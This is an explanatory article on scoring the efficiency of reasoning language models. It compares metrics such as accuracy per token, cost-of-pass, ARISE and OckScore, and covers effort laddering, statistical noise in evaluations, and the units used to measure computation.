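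The slope Yin and colleagues reported leads to the same conclusion. At 0.23 points per 1,000 tokens, using the whole allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens would raise accuracy by 7.5 points. Qwen3-0.6B could exceed this limit only if it used fewer tokens with thinking on than with thinking off on many of the problems it newly solved. Its score of 0.27 on SWE-bench Verified is even harder to believe, since it would have had to resolve at least 27% of the benchmark's real software issues. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20B, which has more than thirty times as many parameters, scores 37.4% on the same benchmark at low effort.

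The doubt extends to larger models too. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 0.49 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, implies that it got at most 51% right with thinking off. That seems very low for one of the leading models of 2025. Perhaps the calculation behind the tables differs from the formula, or some of the token counts fell as effort rose. Either way, the rankings need recalculating from the individual runs before anyone relies on them.

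## How do scores based on accuracy per token or cost per correct answer work?

Scores for choosing the model that gives the most correct answers for the money usually divide accuracy by cost, or cost by accuracy. ARISE does not serve this purpose.

### Correct answers per thousand tokens

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define token efficiency as

1,000 × correct answers / total output tokens

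The token total includes tokens spent on problems the model got wrong. Kaiser and colleagues add up the correct answers and the tokens over the whole benchmark before dividing, because averaging a separate ratio for each problem can give a very different result. Suppose one model solves two problems in 50 and 1,950 tokens, and another solves each of them in 500. Using totals, the first model gives one correct answer per 1,000 tokens and the second gives two. But the first model's separate ratios are 20 and 0.5, which average about 10, while the second model's average is still 2. Averaging the ratios puts the first model far ahead, although it used twice as many tokens, because a single quick success, perhaps a lucky guess, can dominate the average.

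Kaiser and colleagues tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles in which a series of statements changes several people's attributes and the model must work out one person's final state. Each model attempted about 1,400 or 14,000 puzzles. The rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency was 0.63, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 (92% versus 89%), but o3 was more efficient because it used fewer tokens per puzzle (5,869 versus 6,897).

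The score also splits into three parts: the share of runs that finish within the token limit, the accuracy of those that finish, and the average length. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as o4-mini but less than half as efficient. It was usually right when it finished, but it often reached the limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and answer combined. A higher limit could raise or lower its score, since it would allow more correct answers but also more tokens.

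Some puzzles take more work than others, so a long answer isn't necessarily wasteful. Kaiser and colleagues therefore count the conditions a solver must check and the updates it must apply, and divide the tokens by that count. The models averaged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work. Models that are verbose on one benchmark tend to be verbose on others. Among 14 open-weight models tested on four benchmarks, the median correlation between rankings on different benchmarks was 0.64 for efficiency and 0.34 for accuracy, though both figures are quite uncertain with only 14 models.

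### Why a ratio favours quick guesses

A model that is right 50% of the time using 100 tokens per answer gives five correct answers per 1,000 tokens. One that is right 95% of the time using 1,000 tokens per answer gives 0.95. The first model therefore scores more than five times higher on accuracy per token, although it gets half of its answers wrong.

Real models show the same effect. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and token use for 37 models and settings on 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. The problems were chosen because the number of tokens used on them varies widely between models. The efficiency figures in the last column come from the paper's results for GPT-5.5.

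| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 260 | 1.00 |
| Low | 75% | 1,603 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 86% | 4,692 | 0.18 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 0.09 |
| Extra high | 90% | 13,271 | 0.07 |

The efficiency ranking is the reverse of the accuracy ranking. GPT-5.5 does about 15 times better on efficiency without reasoning than at the highest effort, but without reasoning it fails nearly three in four problems.

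A ratio of accuracy to tokens fixes the value of accuracy in advance, so doubling the accuracy justifies at most doubling the tokens. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of small vision-language models by the company DatologyAI, uses the same kind of ratio but counts arithmetic operations instead of tokens. It acknowledges that dividing by accuracy weights accuracy linearly, and leaves readers to judge whether that suits their application. The weighting matters less when two models are about equally accurate. DatologyAI's own model scored 69.1% and Qwen3.5-4B scored 70.4%, but the Qwen model needed 35 times as much computation per correct answer, which few users would accept for a gain of 1.3 percentage points.

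### Counting only the gain from reasoning

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, ask a narrower question: is it worth turning reasoning on? Their Token Economy Score divides the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the increase in tokens:

(accuracy with reasoning − baseline accuracy) / (tokens with reasoning / baseline tokens)

The baseline is a version of the model that doesn't reason or, for Gemini models, the best non-reasoning model from any developer. If the short answers in the invented divisibility example are the baseline, model A gains 50 points for ten times the tokens and scores 5, while model B gains 5 points and scores 0.5. Wani and colleagues treat 1 as the break-even point, so a fivefold increase in tokens has to raise accuracy by five percentage points. They describe this as a convention that users can change.

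Wani and colleagues collected 151 results on seven benchmarks, mostly from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 9 to 13 comparisons per benchmark. The average score was highest on the AIME, and was also above 1 on LiveCodeBench and on IFBench, a test of following instructions. It was low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The researchers conclude that the structure of a task matters more than its difficulty, and that reasoning helps when each step depends on the last but does little when the model has to recall facts.

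That fits what Zhao and colleagues found on factual questions, but seven benchmarks are weak evidence for a rule about task types. The study lists IFBench as instruction following but groups it with the step-by-step tasks in its results. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that baseline accuracy may also explain part of the pattern, because a model that already does well without reasoning has little room to improve.

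They also report that the score falls as effort rises in every model family with several effort levels. Much of this fall is arithmetic, because accuracy can't rise above 100%, so the score must eventually fall as the token count grows, even if accuracy keeps improving. On the AIME, GPT-5.2's score fell from 8.0 at medium effort to 3.8 at extra-high effort, although its accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points. A user deciding whether to raise the effort needs a direct comparison of the two levels, which gives 1.02, just above break-even.

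The Token Economy Score has the same fault as the slope metric: it penalises a loss of accuracy less when the model used more tokens. Such losses were small in these data. The larger of the two that Wani and colleagues list was 1.7 points, or about three questions, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond.

### The cost of getting one correct answer

Cost-of-pass turns the ratio upside down, like the tokens per correct answer in the divisibility example, but usually in money. For an attempt that costs C and succeeds with probability R, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as

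cost-of-pass = C / R

This is the expected number of tokens needed to get a correct answer if repeated attempts are independent. It is 200 for the model that is right half the time and 1,053 for the one that is right 95% of the time.

The score for a whole benchmark depends on whether the evaluator averages before or after dividing. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, using 100 tokens per attempt. Dividing the average tokens per attempt by the average accuracy gives 200 tokens per correct answer, which is right for someone who tries both problems equally often and counts the successes. Someone who needs both problems solved should instead calculate the expected tokens for each problem, about 111 and 1,000, and then average them to get 556. DatologyAI's study uses the first method, and Erol and colleagues use the second. With the second method, one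 problem that the model can never solve makes the average infinite.

The frontier cost-of-pass avoids this by taking the cheapest option for each problem from a set that includes a human expert. Erol and colleagues assume that the expert always succeeds, and put the expert's cost at up to $20 for an AIME problem and $58 for a GPQA Diamond question. They used this measure to track how costs fell as developers released new models, and to score single models by pairing each one with the expert.

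In that form, the score mostly depends on how many problems the model failed in all eight of its attempts. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored $14.67 per AIME problem, which is the average when the expert is paid for 22 of the 30 problems and the rest cost almost nothing. An attempt with Claude cost about 13 times as much as one with GPT-4o mini, but this did not visibly affect the score.

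The expert's fee therefore sets the cost of a failure. When Erol and colleagues replaced American fees with Indian ones, the cost of an AIME expert fell from $20 to $4.55, and o1, which was expensive but accurate, dropped from second to fourth among the ten models. They interpret the results the same way, saying that cheaper experts lower the penalty for errors, which favours cheaper models.

### What a free verifier hides

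Cost-of-pass assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost and try again after every failure. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results exclude the cost of checking answers and any harm from failed attempts, such as an agent booking the wrong flight.

If checking an answer takes the equivalent of v tokens, the expected cost becomes (C + v)/R. The model that is right half the time then has a lower expected cost than the one that is right 95% of the time only if v is below 900, because above that, checking its extra wrong answers uses more tokens than its shorter answers save.

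An unreliable verifier causes a different problem, because cost-of-pass counts only correct answers and not the wrong ones that the user accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the user stops at the first accepted answer. About 9% of the answers accepted from the less accurate model will be wrong, compared with 0.5% from the more accurate one.

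Erol and colleagues demonstrate an extreme case by telling Llama 3.1 8B to pick options at random on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was about a fiftieth of a cent, compared with about $8 for the best real model, including the expert's fees. A guesser needs only about four attempts per question, but someone who already knows the answer has to identify the correct attempt. To prevent guessing from scoring well, Erol and colleagues suggest excluding random guessers, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failures.

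The assumption that answers can be checked for free also explains the paper's finding on majority voting. The paper tested voting with three and four attempts on six models without special reasoning training, using six sets of problems, and voting never reduced the frontier cost. It concludes that the gains in accuracy rarely justify the cost. But when success rates are known, the formula guarantees this result. Suppose one attempt costs C and is right with probability R. A vote among k attempts can be right only if at least one of them is right, and the chance of that is at most kR. The vote costs kC, so its cost-of-pass is at least kC/kR, which equals the cost-of-pass of a single attempt. People use voting where answers are hard to check, since a free verifier would make it unnecessary, and the finding gives no reason to avoid voting in those cases.

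Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, can do better because a revision is not an independent attempt. It reduced the frontier cost by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias, but did not reduce it on the other four sets. Asking the model to estimate a token budget and then keep to it reduced the cost on all six, by between 0.2% and 66.6%. Some of these figures may depend on very few problems. The budget method's reductions of 66.6%, 50% and 16.6% are close to two-thirds, a half and a sixth, which is what we would expect if almost all the cost came from a handful of problems left to the expert and the method solved one or two of them.

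### Subtracting cost from value

A user who gets one answer per problem, and can't easily check it, needs a different calculation: the value of the correct answers minus the cost of producing them. METR's expenditure-adjusted score works this way. Let s(x) be the model's score when it spends x, and let U(s, x) be the value of that outcome to the user. The evaluator finds the spending that gives the highest value, then reports the score that would be worth just as much if it were free:

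U(adjusted score, 0) = the maximum over x of U(s(x), x)

If a correct answer is worth V tokens and each token costs the same, the adjusted score is the highest value of s(x) − x/V. The table applies this to models A and B from the divisibility example, which can each give a short answer of 60 tokens or a long one of 600.

| Value of a correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 20%, short answer | 65%, short answer |
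| 2,000 tokens | 50%, long answer | 72%, short answer |
| 50,000 tokens | 78.8%, long answer | 78.8%, long answer |

The value of a correct answer changes both the scores and the best way to use each model. B is far ahead when a correct answer is worth little, because its short answers are accurate. The models tie when a correct answer is worth a lot, because both reach 80% accuracy with long answers.

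Subtraction also handles the case that a ratio gets wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time with 1,000 tokens is better than one that is right 50% of the time with 100 whenever a correct answer is worth more than 2,000 tokens, or two cents at $10 per million tokens.

The drawback is that someone has to state V. No single figure will suit both a student checking homework and a company looking for a security flaw, so an evaluator should publish the adjusted score for several values. Ratios can be calculated without stating a value, but they still imply one. Even with a free verifier, another attempt is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than the cost-of-pass.

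OckBench ranks models by subtraction, using a fixed exchange rate. Its OckScore is

accuracy − 10 × ln(tokens / 10,000 + 1)

where accuracy is in percentage points and tokens is the average per problem. Du and colleagues subtract the cost because they want correctness to come first, with short but wrong answers ranking below long but correct ones. GPT-5.5 scores 25.7 without reasoning, 82.2 at medium effort and 81.6 at extra-high effort, so the setting that won under the ratio now comes last of its five.

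Because of the logarithm, the accuracy gain needed to offset extra tokens depends on the answer's length. Doubling the tokens from 20,000 to 40,000 must raise accuracy by 5.1 points, and for very long answers the gain required for a doubling approaches 6.9 points. Du and colleagues chose a logarithm because reasoning lengths vary so widely. But the penalty doesn't match what users pay, since an extra 10,000 tokens always add the same amount to the bill but are penalised by about 4 points when added to 10,000 and less than 1 point when added to 100,000.

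The factor of 10 is also a judgement. Du and colleagues chose it partly because it ranks stronger and larger models above weaker ones from the same family, as they expected. They say it is not an economic exchange rate. The overall ranking changes little for factors between 5 and 15, but by their formula, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort overtakes medium effort for first place once the factor drops below about 8.7.

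### Scores that look at the reasoning

The scores above depend only on the final answer and the tokens or money used, so they cannot distinguish a model that reasoned carefully from one that repeated itself for the same number of tokens.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to measure wasted tokens. They split each response into solutions, each ending in an answer, and defined two measures. Outcome efficiency is the share of tokens up to the first correct answer, or zero if the model never reaches one. Process efficiency is the share of tokens in solutions that take a new approach, with another language model judging which approaches are the same. When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview had an outcome efficiency of 4.3%. Its solutions used seven approaches, including counting objects and converting the numbers to binary, which gave it a process efficiency of 35.8%.

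A model can score well on either measure without reasoning well. Process efficiency ignores correctness, so a single wrong solution scores 100%. Outcome efficiency ignores how long the model took to reach its first correct answer and counts all checking after that as waste, although the model has no answer key and can't be sure when to stop. On 500 competition problems, QwQ solved 93% and had an outcome efficiency of 52.3%. Llama 3.3 70B solved 75.4%, but because it gave one solution per problem, its outcome efficiency was also 75.4%, higher than QwQ's.

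*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) extends the idea to wrong answers. If a model abandons a correct early idea and ends up wrong, the paper's "underthinking" score counts the tokens after that idea as wasted. Unlike QwQ, which needed to stop sooner, such a model may have needed to pursue one line of thought for longer.

*ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking the reasoning itself. It generates logic problems from invented words, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training, and gives every statement a logical depth. A premise has depth 0, a statement that follows directly from premises has depth 1, and so on up to the conclusion. A language model extracts the statements from the written reasoning, and a program checks whether each one follows from the premises and how deep it is. The score is the depth reached per unit of computation.

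Fu and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows results on the hardest problems, which have a depth of 11. The last column is depth divided by tokens.

| Model | Average depth reached | Tokens | Depth per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-thinking | 10.5 | 16,800 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on | 10.3 | 3,500 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.8 | 6,000 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 4.7 | 700 | 6.7 |

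The depth column adds information. Claude Opus 4.5 got almost as far as the large Qwen model with about a fifth of the tokens, while the small DeepSeek model wrote more than Claude and got less than half as far. But dividing by tokens again rewards brevity, and Qwen3-4B ranks first although it stops less than halfway to the conclusion. Fu and colleagues call such models "Lazy Guessers" and attribute their apparent efficiency to brevity, so they also plot depth and cost separately.

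The method works only where a program can verify each step, and Fu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to open-ended questions. It also measures only what the model writes down, so a model that skips steps may score lower than it should. Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell to 62% on highly complex problems, even though its valid steps went nearly all the way to the conclusion on average.

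## How would the metrics score the same set of runs?

To compare the metrics, suppose five models, A to E, attempt the same 100 problems once at low effort and once at high effort. (A and B are not the models from the divisibility example.) At low effort, all five models use 1,000 tokens per problem.

| Model | Correct at low effort | Gained at high effort | Lost at high effort | Correct at high effort | Tokens per problem at high effort |
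|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 4,000 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 4,000 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 4,000 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 4,000 |
| E | 60 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 8,000 |

Four measures give these scores:

| Model | Solved at either level | Slope, in points per 1,000 tokens | ARISE | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 3.3 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
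| B | 80 | 3.3 | −0.35 | 0.175 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| D | 60 | −1.7 | −0.20 | 0.138 |
| E | 60 | −0.7 | −0.40 | 0.069 |

The number of problems solved at one or both effort levels is the low-effort total plus the problems gained at high effort, so B has 60 + 20 = 80. High effort uses 3,000 extra tokens per problem, or 7,000 for E, so the slope per 1,000 extra tokens is 10/3 for A and B, 0 for C, −5/3 for D and −5/7 for E.

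ARISE multiplies each gain by 1/4 and each loss by 4, or by 8 for E, and averages over the 100 problems:

- A: 10 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.025
- B: (20 × 0.25 − 10 × 4) / 100 = −0.35
- C: 0, because no result changed
- D: −5 × 4 / 100 = −0.20
- E: −5 × 8 / 100 = −0.40

For the last column, A and B each get 70 correct answers from 400,000 tokens. C gets 90 and D gets 55 from the same number of tokens, and E gets 55 from 800,000.

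### Where the rankings disagree

B gained the most problems, so it improves the most if we count every problem solved at either level. It ties with A on slope and on correct answers per token. It scores far below A on ARISE, and also below D, whose accuracy fell. At these weights, B would have needed 160 gains to offset its 10 losses, and there are only 100 problems.

D and E lose the same five problems, but E uses twice as many tokens as D at high effort. Only ARISE and the per-token ratio rank E below D. The slope ranks E above D, and so does Wani and colleagues' Token Economy Score, which is −0.6 for E and −1.25 for D.

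C is the most accurate model at both levels, yet it scores zero on slope and ARISE, behind A. The per-token ratio reflects the 300,000 extra tokens that C wasted at high effort only if the evaluator calculates it at both levels, which shows it falling from 0.9 to 0.225.

### Matching the measure to the question

Much of this disagreement arises because the measures answer different questions.

| What the user wants to know | Suitable measure | Result in the example |
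|---|---|---|
| How many problems can I solve if I can check the answers? | Solved at either level, or pass@k | C, then B |
| Which model and effort level should I use if I get one answer per problem? | Accuracy at each level, minus the cost | C at low effort |
| How much accuracy do extra tokens buy? | Slope between two levels | A and B tie |
| How many correct answers can I get from a fixed supply of tokens? | Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | C at low effort |
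| Will more effort break things that already work? | Gains and losses, counted separately | A and C lose nothing |
| How much does a model improve on its own quick answers, if losses count for much more than gains? | ARISE | A |

Kaiser and colleagues describe their ratio as throughput under a shared token budget, which suits a user with more problems than the budget can cover. With 400,000 tokens, that user could run A at high effort on 100 problems and get 70 right, or at low effort on 400 similar problems and get about 240 right. If there are only 100 problems, the user can't choose the 400-problem option, and the ratio is a poor guide to which effort level to use.

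It is harder to see what decision ARISE would inform. It might help a developer compare versions of a model during training, but the counts of gains and losses would show the same problem with B without depending on ARISE's weights.

### What A's extra answers cost

Raising A's effort uses 3,000 more tokens on each of 100 problems and produces 10 more correct answers, so each extra correct answer takes 30,000 tokens. High effort is therefore worth using only if 1,000 tokens cost less than 1/30, or 0.033, of the value of a correct answer. This threshold equals A's slope, expressed as a fraction. A positive slope is a break-even price only when there are two effort levels, because with more levels it averages over several pairs.

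At $10 per million tokens, the 30,000 tokens for each extra correct answer cost 30 cents. A's average at high effort is much lower, at about 5,700 tokens per correct answer. But that average includes the 60 of 70 correct answers the user could have had at low effort, so it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to raise the effort.

Some real models have a similar break-even point. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that turning thinking on raised Qwen-4B's accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and its average token use from 1,943 to 8,728. That is about 28,000 extra tokens per extra correct answer.

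When a model is already accurate, each extra correct answer can cost far more than the average one. When Du and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from medium to extra-high effort, it answered 8 more of their 200 questions correctly, and the cost of its output rose from $28.20 to $79.60. Each extra correct answer cost about $6.40, compared with an average of 44 cents per correct answer at extra-high effort.

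Whether $6.40 is too much depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, define the price of error as what a user would pay to avoid one mistake. They found that reasoning models were the better choice on difficult mathematics questions once a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting was free. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10.

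As an example, they also estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis at $333, based on average malpractice payouts and the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so the true figure should be higher. Even $333 would easily justify high effort for A, but no price would justify it for D or E, because they make more mistakes at high effort.

### Choosing with and without a verifier

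A user with a reliable verifier can run every problem at low effort and retry only the failures at high effort. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. It solves every problem that the model solved at either level.

| Model | High effort on every problem | Low effort, then high effort on failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 correct, 400,000 tokens | 70 correct, 260,000 tokens |
| B | 70 correct, 400,000 tokens | 80 correct, 260,000 tokens |
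| C | 90 correct, 400,000 tokens | 90 correct, 140,000 tokens |
| D | 55 correct, 400,000 tokens | 60 correct, 260,000 tokens |
| E | 55 correct, 800,000 tokens | 60 correct, 420,000 tokens |

This user should prefer C, then B, then A. B's losses do no harm, because the user keeps the correct low-effort answers and never reruns those problems. Retrying takes 8,000 tokens per extra correct answer with B and 16,000 with A. With C, D and E, retrying adds no correct answers, so the user would do better to stop after low effort.

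Without a verifier, the user must choose one effort level for all problems. C at low effort is still the best option. If C is unavailable and a correct answer is worth more than 30,000 tokens, A and B at high effort are equally good, with 70 correct answers each. If a correct answer is worth less than that, low effort is better, and the other four models tie at 60 correct answers. The large gap between A and B on ARISE matters only to someone who already relies on the low-effort answers, because switching B to high effort would turn 10 of those answers from correct to wrong.

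When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own effort level for each problem from the task description alone, the results were not consistently better than assigning levels at random. A user without a verifier therefore can't count on getting B's 80 correct answers.

Sun and colleagues report that laddering matched or beat the highest effort level for every model and benchmark. Its success rate could not have been lower than the highest level's, because they reconstructed it from recorded runs, and it keeps every low-effort success and retries everything else at the highest level. The cost results are more informative. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%, but it raised the cost of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 88.3%. If successes and failures cost about the same, laddering saves money when the share of problems solved at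 low effort is greater than the low-effort cost divided by the high-effort cost. For A, the share is 60% and the cost ratio is 25%, so laddering would save money.

Laddering also gives the model a second attempt, which would help even at the same effort level. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues used recorded runs from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. These are the results for GPT-5.6-sol:

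| Attempts, with a retry only after failure | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering did much better than two attempts at low effort. Two attempts at extra-high effort solved slightly more tasks than laddering, but each additional solved task cost about $73. In the invented example, comparing the 80 tasks B solved with two attempts to the 70 it solved with one high-effort attempt would likewise be unfair.

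### Whether B's losses are noise

B ran only once at each effort level, so its 10 losses may be due to chance. Suppose B always solves 30 of the problems, never solves another 10, and solves each of the remaining 60 half of the time at low effort and two-thirds of the time at high effort. More effort then never lowers B's chance of solving a problem, but a single run at each level would still produce 20 gains and 10 losses on average, as B's did. With unlimited runs per level, B's ARISE score would be 0.025, the same as A's, instead of −0.35.

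Running the 10 lost problems again at high effort would help to settle this. If high effort reliably causes these failures, all 10 will fail again. If the losses were the kind of luck just described, about seven will succeed. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall in success rate from 80% to 60%, would take about eight new runs of each problem at each effort level for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The original runs cannot count, because the evaluator selected these problems for having succeeded at low effort and failed at high effort.

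The numbers of gains and losses also show how strong the evidence for an overall change is. By an exact McNemar test, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as A's (10 gains, no losses) 0.2% of the time, and one as uneven as B's (20 gains, 10 losses) 10% of the time. The evidence that high effort helps is therefore much stronger for A, although both models have the same slope. D and E each have five losses and no gains, a split as uneven as chance would produce 6% of the time, so even their decline could be due to chance.

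Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same problem differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. More runs reduce only prediction noise. The standard error of B's 10-point improvement is 5.4 points with one run per level. If the losses are due to chance, ten runs per level would reduce it to 1.9 points. If B reliably gains the same 20 problems and loses the same 10, the standard error would stay at 5.4 points however many runs there were, and only more problems would reduce it.

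Wang compared many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, prediction noise was about six times larger on SWE-bench Verified. Two effort levels of one model are also closely related, so repeated runs are probably a good first step for B.

Readers can quickly check published counts, because wrong-to-right changes minus right-to-wrong changes must equal the change in the number of correct answers. *When More Thinking Hurts* fails this check. It reports 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong as DeepSeek-R1-32B's budget rose from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. The paper describes one answer per problem at each budget, so the net gain of 111 correct answers is impossible with only 60 problems.

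Repeated runs are also less useful if the evaluator counts a problem as solved whenever any run succeeds. Sun and colleagues scored DeepSWE this way, with four runs per effort level, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when moving from high to extra-high effort. But a task with a 25% chance of success per run has a 68% chance of at least one success in four. Even if effort made no difference, the model would solve such a task at one level and fail it at the next 22% of the time. Comparing the average success rate at each level makes better use of the same four runs.

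## In what unit should computation be counted?

The scores described so far mostly measure computation in tokens or dollars. Evaluators can also count arithmetic operations, elapsed time or energy, and a model that looks efficient in one unit can look wasteful in another.

| Unit | What it captures | What distorts it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much a model writes | Model size, tokenizers, text the model rereads | Yin and colleagues, Kaiser and colleagues |
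| Dollars | What a user pays | Discounts, competition, changing prices | ARC Prize, Erol and colleagues |
| Arithmetic operations | How much calculation a model does | Undisclosed model sizes, limits on memory speed | DatologyAI |
| Elapsed time | How long a user waits | Hardware, other users, parallel attempts | Zellinger and Thomson, who price waiting |
| Energy | Electricity used | Hardware, number of users sharing it | Testers of chips and data centres |

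### Tokens

Tokens work well for comparing effort levels of one model, because each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. They are less reliable for comparing different models, since a large model does far more computation per token than a small one. Prices give some idea of the gap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists output prices of $75 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A score per token counts a token from either model the same, although one costs 188 times as much as the other.

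Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ between developers, so the same answer can have different token counts on different models. The effect of this difference depends on the scoring formula. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese high-school exam questions, multiplies the credit for a correct answer by 1 + 0.15 × ln(4,096/tokens). If one model's tokenizer split the same text into 10% more tokens, that credit would fall by 1.4 points out of 100, whereas an answer with five times as many tokens would lose 24 points. Tokenizers could therefore reverse the ranking of two models that write answers of similar length, but they matter much less when one model writes several times as much as the other.

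An evaluator could remove the effect of different tokenizers by recounting every answer with the same one, but that requires the full text. Developers of closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders must rely on the developer's own count.

### Dollars and cached input

Prices partly reflect model size, and they also cover the text a model reads. This matters for agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a 1,000-token task and writes 1,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, reading everything so far before each one. It writes 20,000 tokens but reads 210,000. At invented prices of $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million read, the run costs 62 cents, about two-thirds of it for reading.

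Developers charge less for input that the system has recently processed and cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the same run costs 28 cents. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) left cached tokens out of their estimates for GPQA Diamond, where there were few of them, but had to include them for SWE-bench Verified, where cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost.

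Prices also reflect the market. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models listed at zero dollars, which they took to be promotions, and noticed that some models became more expensive when cheap providers stopped offering them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes how a chip shortage could raise the price of the best models even as efficiency improves. A dollar figure therefore describes what a user would pay, but is weaker evidence of how much computation a model needed.

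### Operations, time and energy

A count of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on prices. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model with ten times as many active parameters does about ten times the arithmetic per token. But outsiders can only guess the size of most closed models, and arithmetic often isn't what limits the hardware's speed. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) explains that a system processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic, whereas memory speed limits how fast it writes the answer.

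For this reason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index for Epoch AI that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold by this index, but 2.6-fold when only arithmetic is counted.

Elapsed time depends on how busy the hardware is. Providers process many users' requests together, which is called batching. Each user waits longer, but more users share the cost of the machine. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) quotes results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November 2026 for one class of Nvidia system:

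| Requests at once | Tokens per second, per user | Tokens per second, in total | Time to write 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 804 | 19 seconds |
| 1,536 | 32 | 48,929 | 94 seconds |

The busy system makes each user wait five times as long but produces 61 times as many tokens. The same answer from the same model can therefore cost less but take longer, depending on how the provider runs it.

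*LiveK12Bench* avoids this problem by using tokens as a stand-in for time. When Wang, Yin and colleagues limited answers to about 3,200 tokens, a tenth of the usual allowance, most models' accuracy on a set of long problems fell to about half. This limit doesn't depend on the hardware, but a user can't work out from it which model would finish first, because writing 3,200 tokens takes 64 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 160.

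Ten attempts of 600 tokens each, run in parallel, take about as long as one attempt but cost ten times as much. With agents, part of the elapsed time is spent waiting for tools. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a hardware benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London, therefore separates the model's computing time from this waiting time. Its researchers say that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same."

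Energy matters most to someone running a data centre with a limited power supply. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists power use, speed and cost among its hardware measures. Evaluators of closed models can rarely use energy as a unit, because they cannot see which chips produced an answer or how many other requests shared them.

### How fast dollar scores age

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The decline was fastest when a score had just been reached, at 66%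 per quarter, and slowed to 32% per quarter two years later.

If the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold per year, it is 3.6 times lower after six months. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of closed models rarely change the price of an existing model, so an older model's recorded cost usually remains correct for that model, but it stops being a good guide to what that level of performance costs.

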